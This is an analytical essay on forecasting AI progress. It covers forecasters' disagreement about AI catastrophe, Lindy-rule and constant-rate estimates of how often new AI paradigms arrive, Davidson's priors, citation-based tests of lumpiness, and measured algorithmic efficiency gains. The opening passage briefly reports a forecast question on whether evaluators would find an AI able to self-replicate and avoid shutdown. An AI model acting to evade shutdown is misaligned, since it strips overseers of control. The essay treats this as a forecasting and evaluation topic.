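| AI efficiency improves fast | 0.06% | 0.00% |

The question about evaluators asked whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would find that an AI could replicate on its own and avoid shutdown. The median concerned participant thought this 25% likely and the median sceptic 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for a typical pair with one person from each group, learning the answer would cut the expected gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. That is about 5% of the disagreement, and no other question on the list was clearly better at bringing the groups together.

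The best questions for individuals were more informative than the best questions for groups. The median person in the concerned group had a best question worth 5.3% of the maximum, and the median sceptic had one worth 9.5%. But the best question differed from person to person, so answering one person's would be of little use to anyone else.

No question on the list asked whether researchers would find a new basic method. The closest one was about fast gains in AI efficiency, and it scored almost nothing with either group. The groups disagreed about catastrophe, but both were confident that AI would surpass humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (the median sceptic gave this 90% and the median concerned participant 88%). Someone who is sure that the methods will come but doubts that they will kill everyone could learn nothing about the risk of catastrophe from a new method.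 The low score therefore doesn't show that new paradigms are unimportant for AGI forecasts. An equivalent study of paradigms would need a different ultimate question, such as whether AGI will exist by 2035, and participants who disagree about it.

The lesson that does carry over is that a question's wording can change which way an event moves forecasts. The list contained two versions of a question about accidents in which AI kills growing numbers of people. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk of catastrophe if such accidents happened was 37% in one version and 17% in the other, compared with about 23% in both if they didn't. Forecasters could see the same kind of event as evidence that AI is dangerous or as a shock that makes governments act. When asked why experts in the interview study had treated a different warning sign as bad news, the Forecasting Research Institute pointed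 to the tiny sample and suggested that being shut out of services by AI might not provoke the same reaction as deaths would.

A new AI method could be just as ambiguous. If a laboratory announced that it had dropped the transformer, an optimist might conclude that new paradigms are arriving as expected, while a sceptic might conclude that the laboratory had run out of ways to improve transformers. So forecasters need to state in advance which way such news would move them.

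### Changes of mind so far

All these scores come from what people say would change their minds, which may differ from what does change them. The Institute's studies also recorded some actual changes, which had little to do with the arguments. Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates during the eight weeks, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

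Between July 2023 and early 2024, the superforecasters in the interview study could also revise their forecasts. Of the seven who answered again, five kept the same estimate of extinction risk. One raised it from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues could not tell whether these two had responded to events in those months or changed their minds while working through combinations of scenarios.

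Metaculus's forecast that the transformer would keep its lead until January 2027 bears more directly on paradigms. It rose from 72% in October 2024 to 98% in November 2025. Part of that rise would have happened without any news, because a challenger had less time left each month. If a successor was equally likely to take over at any time, the passage of time alone should have raised the forecast to about 84%, a little under half of the actual rise.

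Something else must explain the rest. The forecasters may have seen that new gains were coming from training and not from architecture. For example, DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight reasoning model released in January 2025, is a transformer. They may also have realised that any successor able to win by 2027 would have to be visible already. Or the group itself may have changed as more people joined. None of these explanations implies that new paradigms have stopped arriving.

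Forecasts of AGI itself are harder to interpret. Metaculus medians moved later while measured capabilities rose, but these trends can be consistent. A forecaster who thinks AGI depends on a discovery that is equally likely in any year will always put the median the same distance ahead. If that distance is six years, the date moves a year later for every year that passes without the discovery, with no loss of confidence. Each such year should also make them suspect that the yearly chance is lower than they thought, which moves the date a bit later still. In late July 2026, Metaculus's median for the first general AI system was October 2032.

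Someone who extends a trend, by contrast, should keep their forecast date if progress is on schedule and move it earlier if progress is faster. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the arrival of advanced AI, put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at 4 to 4.5 months. Ten more doublings would take almost six years at the old pace of seven months each, and about three and a half years at the new one.

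But a faster trend is weak evidence about how often new paradigms arrive. We would expect it if reasoning training was a new paradigm that developers are now exploiting, but also if developers simply spent more on the methods they had. Forecasters who think LLMs will stop short of AGI can accept every point on the curve and keep their forecasts, provided they expected LLMs to get this far. If they predicted an earlier stop, the curve is evidence against their view, and they should say how much it has changed their forecasts.

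The Forecasting Research Institute's own panel remains much more cautious. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median panellist gave an 80% chance, so the experts' numbers together imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The Institute also defined AGI strictly, requiring it to beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. A panellist could be impressed by everything AI did in 2026 and still give a late date, because AGI would be delayed if AI fell short in even one of those occupations.

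### Is the dispute about facts at all?

Fisher and Severini object that the dispute over new paradigms is about philosophy of history, not facts. On their view, one side believes human ingenuity finds a way around obstacles, the other believes every run of successes ends, and no result from a laboratory would refute either belief.

The eight-week collaboration gives this objection some support. Rosenberg and colleagues found that sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants started from cases in which a more intelligent species arrived and less intelligent ones died out, as large mammals did on most continents after humans came. They were also more willing to trust arguments with several steps. Dozens of hours of discussion moved almost nobody, and the best available question would close 5% of the gap, so something other than facts about the next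 few years seems to have kept the groups apart.

Evidence still matters when forecasters start from different philosophies, because a philosophy affects a forecast only by changing its probabilities, and evidence can bear on those probabilities. The belief that ingenuity finds a way implies that new paradigms will arrive at a high rate, while the belief that successes run out implies a low or falling rate. Once forecasters put numbers on these rates, they can revise them as new paradigms arrive or fail to arrive.

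A philosophy of history can act as a strong starting opinion. Someone might give odds of 99 to 1 that new paradigms arrive every 30 years rather than every 5. One arrival within three years would raise their probability for the faster rate from 1% to less than 5%, which would look like stubbornness to an optimist. But three arrivals in close succession would raise it above 50%. Evidence can therefore change the belief, though it may take a long time to come in.

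Fisher and Severini have a stronger case if the sides never agree on what counts as an arrival. Then no observation can support or undermine either view, and the dispute is about how to describe what happened. Two forecasters can check whether this applies to them by writing down a definition and each giving a probability of an arrival by a fixed date. If their probabilities match, they had no factual disagreement about arrivals up to that date. If one gives 45% and the other 9.5%, they do disagree, and three years of observation will give both of them useful evidence.

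## How often AI has produced new paradigms

An obvious way to estimate how often new AI paradigms will arrive is to count the past ones, note when they arrived, and assume that the rate will be similar in future. But there are only about half a dozen cases, so small choices about how to count them have large effects on the estimate.

### Alexander's list and the Lindy rule

Alexander's 25% estimate in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* is based on a list of six landmarks that led to today's LLMs. They are neural networks in the 1950s, the multilayer perceptron (a network with extra layers between input and output) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots and training on human feedback in 2022, and reasoning in 2024.

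He turns the dates into a forecast with the Lindy rule, under which the median remaining life of an unexplained process equals its age so far. He had defended the rule shortly before, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, by imagining a walker who knows nothing about geysers and reads on a sign when one last erupted. If that was 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, because the walker would have had to arrive at the very end of an enormous gap. If it was ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely.

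The formula follows from the same idea. Suppose T years have passed since the last event and the present is a random moment in the gap before the next one. The share of the gap that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The wait will last more than t further years only if that share is below T/(T + t), so

P(more than t further years) = T/(T + t)

The transformer is nine years old, so the formula gives a 50% chance that something equally big will arrive within the next nine years and a 25% chance that it will arrive within three. Deep learning is 16 years old on Alexander's dating, which gives a 50% chance of something equally big within 16 years and a 25% chance within about five. The formula works equally well for his other landmarks.

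| An advance as big as | Years since | Median further wait | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 59 | 59 years | 5% |
| Deep learning | 16 | 16 years | 16% |
| Transformer | 9 | 9 years | 25% |
| Human feedback | 4 | 4 years | 43% |
| Reasoning training | 2 | 2 years | 60% |

The forecast therefore depends mostly on how big the user decides the next advance must be. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten thought AGI might need analogue computers, a bigger change than neural networks, and estimated that it would take about 80 years. Another noted that humans had lived without AGI for 300,000 years and put its arrival in the year 302026.

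The rule also has a very long tail. The same rule that gives a 25% chance of a transformer-sized advance by 2029 gives a 10% chance of none before 2107. Another commenter pointed out that the average wait is infinite, so nine years is the median wait and shouldn't be read as a due date.

### Does the rule have a good record?

The sharpest objection from readers of Astral Codex Ten concerned 2007. By then, 40 years had passed since the multilayer perceptron, so the Lindy rule would have given a median wait of 40 more years for the next paradigm. Deep learning arrived three years later, although under the rule the chance of a new paradigm that soon would have been only 7%. In 2011, a year after deep learning arrived, the median wait would have been one year.

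A defender of the rule replied that it sometimes guesses too high and sometimes too low but is well calibrated overall. That is true, but it would be true of any history, because the median is too short in the first half of every gap between breakthroughs and too long in the second half. Someone who applied the rule every year would guess too short about half the time and too long the other half, whether breakthroughs came every decade or every millennium. Good calibration in the past therefore doesn't show that the rule suits AI.

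The guarantee also fails if people don't ask at random moments. They mostly ask about the next paradigm when AI is in the news, which tends to be soon after the last paradigm arrived, so the rule gives waits that are too short. A comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* makes the opposite argument about AGI. If the number of people interested in AI timing grows exponentially until AGI arrives, most of them will live near the end of the wait, and the median person will be one doubling time away from AGI. It's hard to see how anyone could check which effect is larger.

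Alexander recommends the rule only "in conditions of true ignorance". In his Astral Codex Ten post about sigmoids, he also gives a 22% chance that AI's current trend, then seven years old, will end within two years. That calculation assumes a Pareto distribution, which has the same long tail as the formula above, and Alexander admits he doesn't know what that assumption means for AI. Critics replied that nobody is truly ignorant in this case. At the least, a forecaster with a list of six dates knows more than just the most recent one.

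### The same list at a constant rate

How a long wait should change a forecast depends on what the forecaster already knows. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten compared three cases. Someone who has waited 17 minutes for a bus that runs every 20 should expect it soon. Someone listening to a Geiger counter that clicks once a minute on average should expect the same wait however long it has been silent. But someone who keeps killing monsters in a video game to get a rare item, without knowing how often it appears, should become more pessimistic with each failure, because the item is probably rarer than it seemed. The Lindy rule fits the video game, and the constant-rate formula fits the Geiger counter.

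To use the constant-rate formula, a forecaster has to estimate the rate, and the estimate from Alexander's list depends on the starting date. If the count starts with neural networks in the mid-1950s, the list has five later arrivals in about 71 years, or 0.07 a year. The chance of at least one more within three years is then 1 − e^(−0.21), or 19%. If the count starts just after deep learning in 2010, there are three arrivals in 16 years, or 0.19 a year, and the chance is 43%.

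One commenter calculated from the list that new paradigms have arrived every 14 years on average. If that rate is constant, the chance of another in the next three years is 19%, however recent the last arrival was. The commenter seemed to take the last arrival, only two years ago, as a sign that the next is a long way off, but it doesn't lower the chance.

Both windows are biased. Anyone who starts in 2010 probably chose that year because a busy period began then, while starting in the 1950s gives equal weight to decades when few people worked on neural networks and computers were millions of times slower. One reply, apparently by Alexander, favours the shorter window, arguing that the goal is to estimate the average time between breakthroughs, with more weight on recent ones because conditions may have changed. This is reasonable, but it replaces the Lindy rule with an estimated rate.

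Even if everyone agreed on which period to count, it would contain too few new paradigms to estimate the rate precisely. Three arrivals in 16 years give a 90% confidence interval of 14% to 77% for the chance of another within three years. Five in 71 years give an interval of 8% to 36%.

The two methods are closely related. Suppose paradigms arrive at a constant rate, but nobody knows even its order of magnitude. (Formally, the logarithm of the rate is equally likely to lie anywhere.) If the nth most recent arrival was T years ago, then

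P(no arrival in the next t years) = (T/(T + t))ⁿ

With n = 1 this is the Lindy formula, so using the Lindy rule amounts to estimating an unknown rate from a single arrival. This makes precise a commenter's complaint that the rule is a statistical argument from one data point. It seems fair to include deep learning in a count of advances as big as the transformer. That makes n = 2 and T = 16, and the three-year chance rises from 25% to 29%. If the multilayer perceptron was also that big, then n = 3 and T = 59, and the chance falls to 14%. Alexander's 25% is a reasonable number within this range, but other numbers in the range fit the list too.

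### Davidson's first-trial probability

Five years earlier, Davidson (2021) made a more careful attempt to forecast from how long people had already waited. His report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, was about AGI rather than new paradigms. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began, and each year learned only how much work had gone into AI and that AGI did not yet exist. He asked what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036.

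Davidson started from Laplace's rule of succession. Under this rule, each trial has the same unknown chance of success, and every value of that chance is considered equally likely at first. After n failures in a row, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2). By the end of 2020, AI had gone 64 years without AGI. If each year counts as a trial, the chance of AGI is 1/66 for the next year and about 20% by 2036.

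He rejected this answer because of what the rule would have implied in 1956, namely a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Nobody should expect that of a hugely ambitious project, and a forecaster who begins too optimistic will still be too optimistic after 64 failures. He therefore let the forecaster choose the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year of trying. In his preferred version, if that probability is 1/N, the chance falls to 1/(N + n) after n failures. Multiplying the yearly chances of failure gives

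P(no AGI in the next t years) = (N + n − 1)/(N + n − 1 + t)

This is the Lindy formula again, with N − 1 years added to the age of the process. The added years represent what the forecaster believed before the wait began. One of Alexander's readers noticed that five minutes after the release of GPT-1, the Lindy rule would have predicted a new paradigm in another five minutes. The added years also fix this problem. Suppose someone thought, before seeing any evidence, that an advance as big as the transformer would take about ten years. Just after the transformer appeared, their median forecast would have been a ten-year wait. After nine years without a successor, they would put the chance of one within the next three years at 14%, compared with 25% under the original Lindy formula.

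The result now depends on N, which Davidson tried to choose by comparing AGI with several reference classes. One was ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years to complete. Another was technologies that transformed work and society, which have been much rarer. He settled on a first-trial probability between 1/1000 and 1/100, with a central value of 1/300, but he called all the arguments for this range fairly weak and thought others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more.

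With N = 300, the formula gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. The 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. Anyone who gave AGI a very low chance in 2021 must therefore have thought it extremely hard from the start, or had other evidence.

Davidson also questioned whether calendar years were the right trials. If AI advances because people work on it, a year with ten times as many researchers should count for more. He tried counting each 1% increase in the total research to date as a trial, and did the same for the computing power used in the largest systems. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 8% with research effort and to 15% with computing power, because he expected both to grow fast. After combining the versions and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, he estimated 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and 20%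 by 2100.

The choice of trial matters for paradigms too. If research effort grows by a steady percentage every year, counting percentage increases gives the same forecast as counting years, which would justify a constant rate. If growth has sped up, as it has in AI, the recent window becomes more relevant. Alexander makes a similar assumption in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* when he answers the objection that the easy discoveries come first. He writes that growing numbers of researchers usually keep the time between advances roughly constant, and that AI's exceptional growth should make the next one come sooner than the Lindy rule suggests. But the claim that the time between advances stays roughly constant supports a constant rate, whereas under the Lindy rule the expected wait grows with every year without an advance.

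A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a visual guide that Epoch AI published in 2022, called the whole approach useless, arguing that there was no clear-cut "first trial" of building AGI and no sensible probability to give it. Davidson had anticipated part of this objection. He argued that the method amounts to a probability distribution over the total amount of work AGI will take, which can be reasonable even if the trials don't correspond to real events. He also tried models in which AGI required several steps in sequence. These gave much lower chances in the early decades but came within a factor of two of the simple model after a few decades, because he left open how many steps remained.

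That defence works for a prior, which is all Davidson claimed to offer. He deliberately left out evidence about how close AI was to human level, and listed the omission as a weakness. The calendar-year version therefore counts the years in which ChatGPT and the reasoning models appeared only as five more years without human-level AI.

### Counting insights and counting papers

The Median Group used insights, a finer unit than paradigms. *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* quotes the group's central assumption that progress in AI depends on accumulating insights. An insight is a fundamental advance in understanding that makes systems more capable without using more resources. This definition excludes gains that come only from more computing power, while Alexander's list doesn't try to separate them. It also gives many more than six data points, since the group's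 2018 timeline of the insights behind current AI goes back to China's Han dynasty.

A larger count makes the rate easier to estimate, but forecasters then need to know how many insights are still missing. As an invented example, suppose researchers have found 150 insights and now find two a year. A forecaster with no idea how many AGI needs could apply the Lindy rule to the count. This would give a median of 150 more insights, or 75 years, and a 25% chance that 50 or fewer would be enough, which would take up to 25 years. These dates are much later than Alexander's because the rule now uses the whole history of the subject rather than the nine years since the transformer.

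Bibliometric studies, which analyse large collections of publications, can date changes in a field without relying on anyone's memory of what mattered. Aniket Pramanick and colleagues tried this for language processing in *A Diachronic Analysis of Paradigm Shifts in NLP Research* (2023). They identified the tasks, methods, datasets and metrics in papers from the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, and used causal-inference techniques to estimate which of these had changed what researchers worked on. Tasks and methods had the most influence, datasets had less, and metrics had very little.

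Their study explains shifts in research topics and doesn't estimate an arrival rate. But the same archive could provide one if someone counted, for example, every method that went from under 1% of papers to over 20% within five years. This count would include methods that were popular for a decade and then disappeared, but it would measure fashion as much as importance. Methods that companies use but don't publish would appear late or never.

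### What a list written in hindsight leaves out

Alexander chose his landmarks because they led to LLMs. Several commenters on Astral Codex Ten were surprised that he listed nothing between 1967 and 2010, and they most often named backpropagation as the omission. Backpropagation, which became widely known in 1986, is the procedure for working out how much each connection in a network contributed to an error. Practically all deep learning depends on it, so it belongs on the list by Alexander's own standard.

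Adding backpropagation to the list removes most of the evidence that paradigms now arrive faster. The original list has five arrivals over 71 years, with a longest gap of 43 years. If five arrivals fell at random over that period, a gap at least that long would occur only about 6% of the time, so the original list suggests that the rate has changed and that the recent window is the better guide. With backpropagation included, the longest gap is 24 years, and six random arrivals would leave a gap at least that long 56% of the time.

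The list also omits some methods that researchers later abandoned. Expert systems attracted heavy commercial investment in the 1980s. One commenter recalled that support vector machines and random forests, two ways of learning to classify data, had once been "all the rage" in machine learning. Someone writing the list in 1985 or 2005 would surely have included some of these methods. The table shows how the constant-rate estimate changes if each counts as an arrival.

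| List | Arrivals | Chance of another within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander's, without 2022 and 2024 | 3 in 71 years | 12% |
| Alexander's | 5 in 71 years | 19% |
| With backpropagation | 6 in 71 years | 22% |
| With expert systems, support vector machines and random forests as well | 9 in 71 years | 32% |
| Alexander's, after 2010 only | 3 in 16 years | 43% |

Historians have had decades to remove entries from the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, but hardly any time to remove those from 2022 and 2024, which may explain some of the apparent acceleration. A historian in 2050 may treat human feedback and reasoning training as details of the transformer era, as Toner already does. If Marcus is right about what AGI needs, that historian might also put symbolic AI back on the list.

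The dates of past paradigms are also uncertain. A commenter proposed 2012 for deep learning, when a network called AlexNet used graphics chips to train on far more images than earlier networks could handle. Another objected that no single year marked the shift, because transformers combined ideas developed between 1997 and 2015. In 2022, two years before o1-preview, researchers published a method for prompting models to reason step by step. Dating paradigms by the first paper would put the arrival of reasoning four years ago and lower the Lindy chance of an equally big advance within three years from 60% to 43%.

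These problems weaken the numbers more than they weaken Alexander's main point. Every row of the table gives at least a 12% chance of a new paradigm within three years, and even the lowest rate implies a 57% chance within 20 years. AI's history therefore doesn't support the sceptical argument that AGI must be many decades away because it needs a new paradigm.

A sceptic's better reply is that AGI may need many new paradigms. One commenter suggested that Alexander's argument fails if 20 to 100 are missing. At the post-2010 rate, 20 would take 107 years on average to arrive. The chance of at least two arriving within five years would be only 24%, compared with 61% for at least one. Past arrivals don't show how many more are needed, so Alexander would have to answer from his comparison of AI with the brain, or from the particular abilities that current models lack.

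### A list fixed in advance

Researchers could build a better reference class by agreeing on the rules before looking at the cases. The candidates should come from sources written at the time, such as each decade's textbooks, review articles and prize citations, so that expert systems are included based on what people thought of them in 1985. Raters who don't know how the list will be used could then score each candidate's size against a written definition. If the rules also excluded methods until five years after their release, recent methods would face some of the scrutiny that old ones have had, though reasoning training would not qualify until 2029.

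The rules should also specify when the count begins and whether a paradigm is dated by its first paper, its first product or its wide adoption. With a record of the number of researchers and the computing power available each year, forecasters could compare the rate of new paradigms per year with the rate per unit of effort. Failed methods need as much attention as successful ones, because forecasters could use the share of promising methods that last to judge how much to trust the newest entries.

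Even a perfect list would be short, so forecasters would learn most by using it to make predictions. The next three years, for example, could help them choose between the 71-year rate and the post-2010 rate. A qualifying arrival in that time would favour the faster rate by 2.3 to 1, and no arrival would favour the slower one by 1.4 to 1. With a five-year delay, forecasters would not know which had happened until the early 2030s.

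## Whether progress comes in a few large steps or many small ones

Lumpiness is the degree to which total progress comes from a few large innovations instead of many small ones. A list of landmarks leaves out the small innovations between them. If those produced most of the gains, AI could keep progressing for years without a new paradigm. If a few large innovations produced most of the gains, forecasts depend on when the next one arrives, and such innovations are too rare to predict well.

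In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from 2019, the economist Robin Hanson explained why the lumpiness of progress matters for predicting when AI will arrive. In his example, human-level AI is two centuries away on average. If it depends on a single discovery, it has a half-percent chance of arriving next year and the same chance in every year after that. If it depends on many small discoveries, it will take about two centuries, give or take 10%, and could not arrive next year. The table shows the same effect in an invented case where AGI is 20 years away on average and the remaining steps arrive at random.

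| Steps still needed | AGI within 5 years | Within 20 years | Within 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 63% | 86% |
| 3 | 4% | 58% | 94% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 54% | 99.5% |

If progress comes in a few large steps, very early and very late dates both become more likely, so someone who expects this could be an optimist or a sceptic.

### Hanson's citation test

Hanson was interested in whether one AI team could suddenly leap ahead of all the others. He had argued about this for a decade with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who thought it could. Yudkowsky's latest evidence was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that became superhuman at Go without using any human knowledge of the game. In a 2018 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that one big gain should hardly change anyone's estimate of how the sizes of gains are distributed, just as one big earthquake hardly changes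 estimates of how big earthquakes tend to be, though two big gains in a row would be stronger evidence.

Yudkowsky had also asked what would change Hanson's mind, short of the world ending. Hanson proposed looking at citations. Bigger advances get more citations, so if progress in machine learning is much lumpier than in other fields, its citations should be more unequally distributed. He expected that they would not be much more unequal than in most fields through history.

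Hanson committed himself more clearly than most people in this dispute. He chose a measure that anyone could check with existing data, and he said which result would count against him. But he didn't say how much more unequal the citations would have to be, so people could still have disagreed about what a modest difference showed.

*Universality of citation distributions* (Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano, 2008) provides the standard of comparison for the test. Raw citation counts are hard to compare across fields, since a paper with 100 citations is about 50 times as common in developmental biology as in aerospace engineering. Radicchi and his co-authors therefore divided each paper's count, c, by c₀, the average for papers from the same field and year. Across 14 fields, the distributions of c/c₀ fell on nearly the same curve, which was close to a lognormal, a distribution in which the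 logarithm of c/c₀ follows a bell curve.

The variance of that bell curve, σ², measures how unequally citations are distributed. At the overall value of 1.3, the top 1% of papers would get about 12% of all citations, the top 10% would get 44%, and the bottom half would get 13%. In 2019 Hanson called this "not that lumpy", which is fair for the top 1% but understates how concentrated citations are in the top 10%.

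The curve is a weaker standard than it appears. The fitted values of σ² ranged from 1.0 to 1.8, enough to move the top tenth's share from 39% to 52%. The only computer science category was cybernetics, with 704 papers from 1999. *Science of science* (2022), a review of citation models, recounts how Waltman, van Eck and van Raan challenged the claim of universality in 2011 by showing that some fields still differ after the division. Radicchi and Castellano responded in 2012 with a new formula, (c/a)^α, with a and α estimated from the data, and nearly all fields matched again.

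That repair doesn't help Hanson, because it makes the curves match by removing the difference that his test is meant to detect. Raising citation counts to a power α stretches or squeezes the whole distribution, so if two fields need different values of α, citations are more unequal in one than in the other. The differences between fields may still be small. *Universality of citation distributions and its explanation* (2020) puts σ between 1 and 1.2 for most journals, fields and institutions, or σ² between 1 and 1.4.

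*Universality of citation distributions for academic institutions and journals* (2014) reports that the most-cited papers follow a power law rather than a lognormal distribution, which makes enormous citation counts more common than the lognormal would predict. A paper that starts a new paradigm would probably be among the most cited, so two fields with the same σ² could still produce such papers at different rates.

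### Do citations measure the size of an advance?

Hanson added two notes to his post within days. In the first, he pointed out that citations might depend only on how an advance ranks in importance within its field. The biggest advance would then get the most citations and the next biggest somewhat fewer, however large the gap between them. All fields would have similar citation curves even if some were much lumpier than others. He thought this unlikely and wanted to see clear evidence that lumpiness varies greatly between fields.

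The case for it is stronger than he allowed. The review in *Science* that gave him the idea for the test also described how papers attract citations partly because they already have many. That process would make citations unequal in any field, whatever the papers contained. So the similarity between fields could mean that they are equally lumpy, or that citations are a poor measure of lumpiness.

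This makes the test lopsided. Suppose, with invented numbers, that citations have a 40% chance of looking unusually unequal if machine learning really is lumpier, and a 10% chance, because of fashion, if it isn't. Unusually unequal citations would then favour the lumpy view by 4 to 1, but ordinary ones would favour Hanson's by only 1.5 to 1.

In the second note, he suggested looking at the value of patents and the citations they receive, which might be more directly relevant. A patent's monetary value doesn't depend on academic habits, but a company that keeps a method secret won't patent it either.

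Secrecy was also the main objection from readers. Some commenters on Overcoming Bias argued that companies do the important work in computer science and have good reasons to hide it. Someone, evidently Hanson, replied that people who called recent progress lumpy were themselves citing published results. That answer was good in 2018 but is weaker now that the leading companies keep so much about their models secret. Another commenter compared AI to the first nuclear bomb, which required many small improvements to be combined before it could explode at all. If AI is like that, citations could show smooth progress in research while capabilities jump.

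*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) comes close to running the test. It analyses 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025 and measures citation inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every paper gets the same number of citations and close to 1 if a single paper gets them all. The coefficient was flat until 2017, when the transformer was introduced, then rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 before falling slightly. If citations were lognormally distributed, that rise would mean the top 1% of papers increased their share of citations from about 13% to 19%.

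A Gini of 0.69 is above the range of 0.52 to 0.66 implied by Radicchi's fields, which would weaken Hanson's case somewhat if this were the comparison he had asked for. But Lu and co-authors measured yearly flows of citations across all of computer science, so their figure also reflects differences between subfields, which Radicchi's method removes. AI's share of the papers grew from 40% to over 55% in the same years, and that alone could have changed the Gini. Lu and co-authors also didn't compare computer science with other fields, and they had little citation data from before 2012. They attribute the rise in the Gini to researchers crowding into one approach, which can follow a fashionable advance as well as a very large one.

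A proper test would divide each paper's citation count by its field's average, then compare machine learning papers with papers from other fields published in the same year. It would need to include conference papers, because machine learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences and Radicchi's data came from journals. Hanson would also need to set a threshold, perhaps σ² above 1.8.

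### Measuring the steps directly

Citations are at best a proxy for how much each method improved AI. Researchers can measure the improvement directly by building models with and without the method. The usual unit is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the method cuts the computing power needed to reach the same performance. If the method needs a third as much, its gain is 3×.

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had made language-model pre-training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They inferred this from records of hundreds of past models, so their total didn't show how much each innovation had contributed. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to measure this by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

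The researchers began with ablations, removing or replacing one component of a model to see how much worse it got. They used a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). A modern activation function was worth 1.17×, and a modern way of encoding word positions was worth 1.44×. Moving the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a manageable range, was worth 1.87×. Different schedules for adjusting the learning rate made almost no difference.

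The individual gains, multiplied together, suggested that a modern transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older recurrent network, but the measured figure was 7.9. Gundlach and his co-authors compare this to a modern car with a Model T engine, which might run worse than the original Model T because its parts don't suit each other. Removing one part from a finished design therefore exaggerates what that part contributed.

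Even in these small models, most of the 7.9-fold gain came from one step, the change from LSTM to early transformer. When the researchers reverted four components at once to resemble an early transformer, efficiency fell by a factor of only 1.33, which leaves about sixfold for that step. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and mixture-of-experts designs brought the total to about 76×, still far short of 22,000×.

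### A gain that grows with spending

The researchers then trained each kind of model at many sizes, to see whether the gains depended on scale. For each one, they fitted the formula

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−a)

where L is the prediction error, C is the computing power, and 1.9 is the error that they assumed no model could avoid. The exponent a was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the early one and 0.067 for the LSTM. So the two transformers improve at almost the same rate as developers spend more, while the LSTM improves more slowly and falls further behind.

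To find the gain, f, set the LSTM's error with computing power C equal to the transformer's error with C/f. Solving for f gives

f ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28

Every tenfold increase in the LSTM's computing power thus nearly doubles the transformer's advantage. The gaps Gundlach and colleagues report fit this pattern. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy error target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one, which takes the LSTM roughly 100 times as much computing power as the easy one.

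Gundlach and colleagues found one other change whose value depends on scale, a shift in how developers divide added computing power between bigger models and more data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of it for size, so that with a hundred times the computing power, a developer would train a model about 29 times as big on only 3.5 times as much data. In 2022, DeepMind researchers showed with a model called Chinchilla that the two should grow about equally, by roughly tenfold each. Following the 2020 advice reduced efficiency only a little in small models but more in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this loss from a published formula, assuming that developers had followed the advice, which they say is unclear for many models.

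Gundlach and colleagues then extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their estimate for 2023 based on the growth of computing power across notable models. The top models that year used more. The breakdown at that scale is below. Each share is of the logarithm of the total gain, because gains multiply and a rise from 1× to 10× should count as much as one from 10× to 100×.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of log gain |
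|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else included | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88%. By this measure, progress in pre-training came mostly from a few large steps, and the largest contributed more than all the others combined. The second-largest step corrected a planning error and was not a new paradigm.

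The result also means that forecasters who see efficiency rise steadily each year may infer a steady supply of discoveries when there was only one discovery and a rising budget. If developers adopted a transformer design once, never improved it, and spent more on it every year, their models would seem to get more efficient each year compared with an LSTM, because the gap widens with scale. Gundlach and colleagues show this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that all use the same method. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at 2× relative to an ordinary transformer.

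### How far to trust the breakdown

The total of 3,360× depends on a very long extrapolation from scaling experiments whose largest model had 29 million parameters. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post about an earlier version of the work, calls it heroic to extrapolate across five orders of magnitude of computing power and notes that the effect of scale might change with scale. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total could range from 485× to 35,860×, and a less cautious way of redrawing the lines gives 17× to 2.16 million×. The two big changes accounted for most of the log gain throughout that test, so their dominance is better supported than the total.

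The LSTM may also have had an unfair disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Better training settings might narrow the gap.

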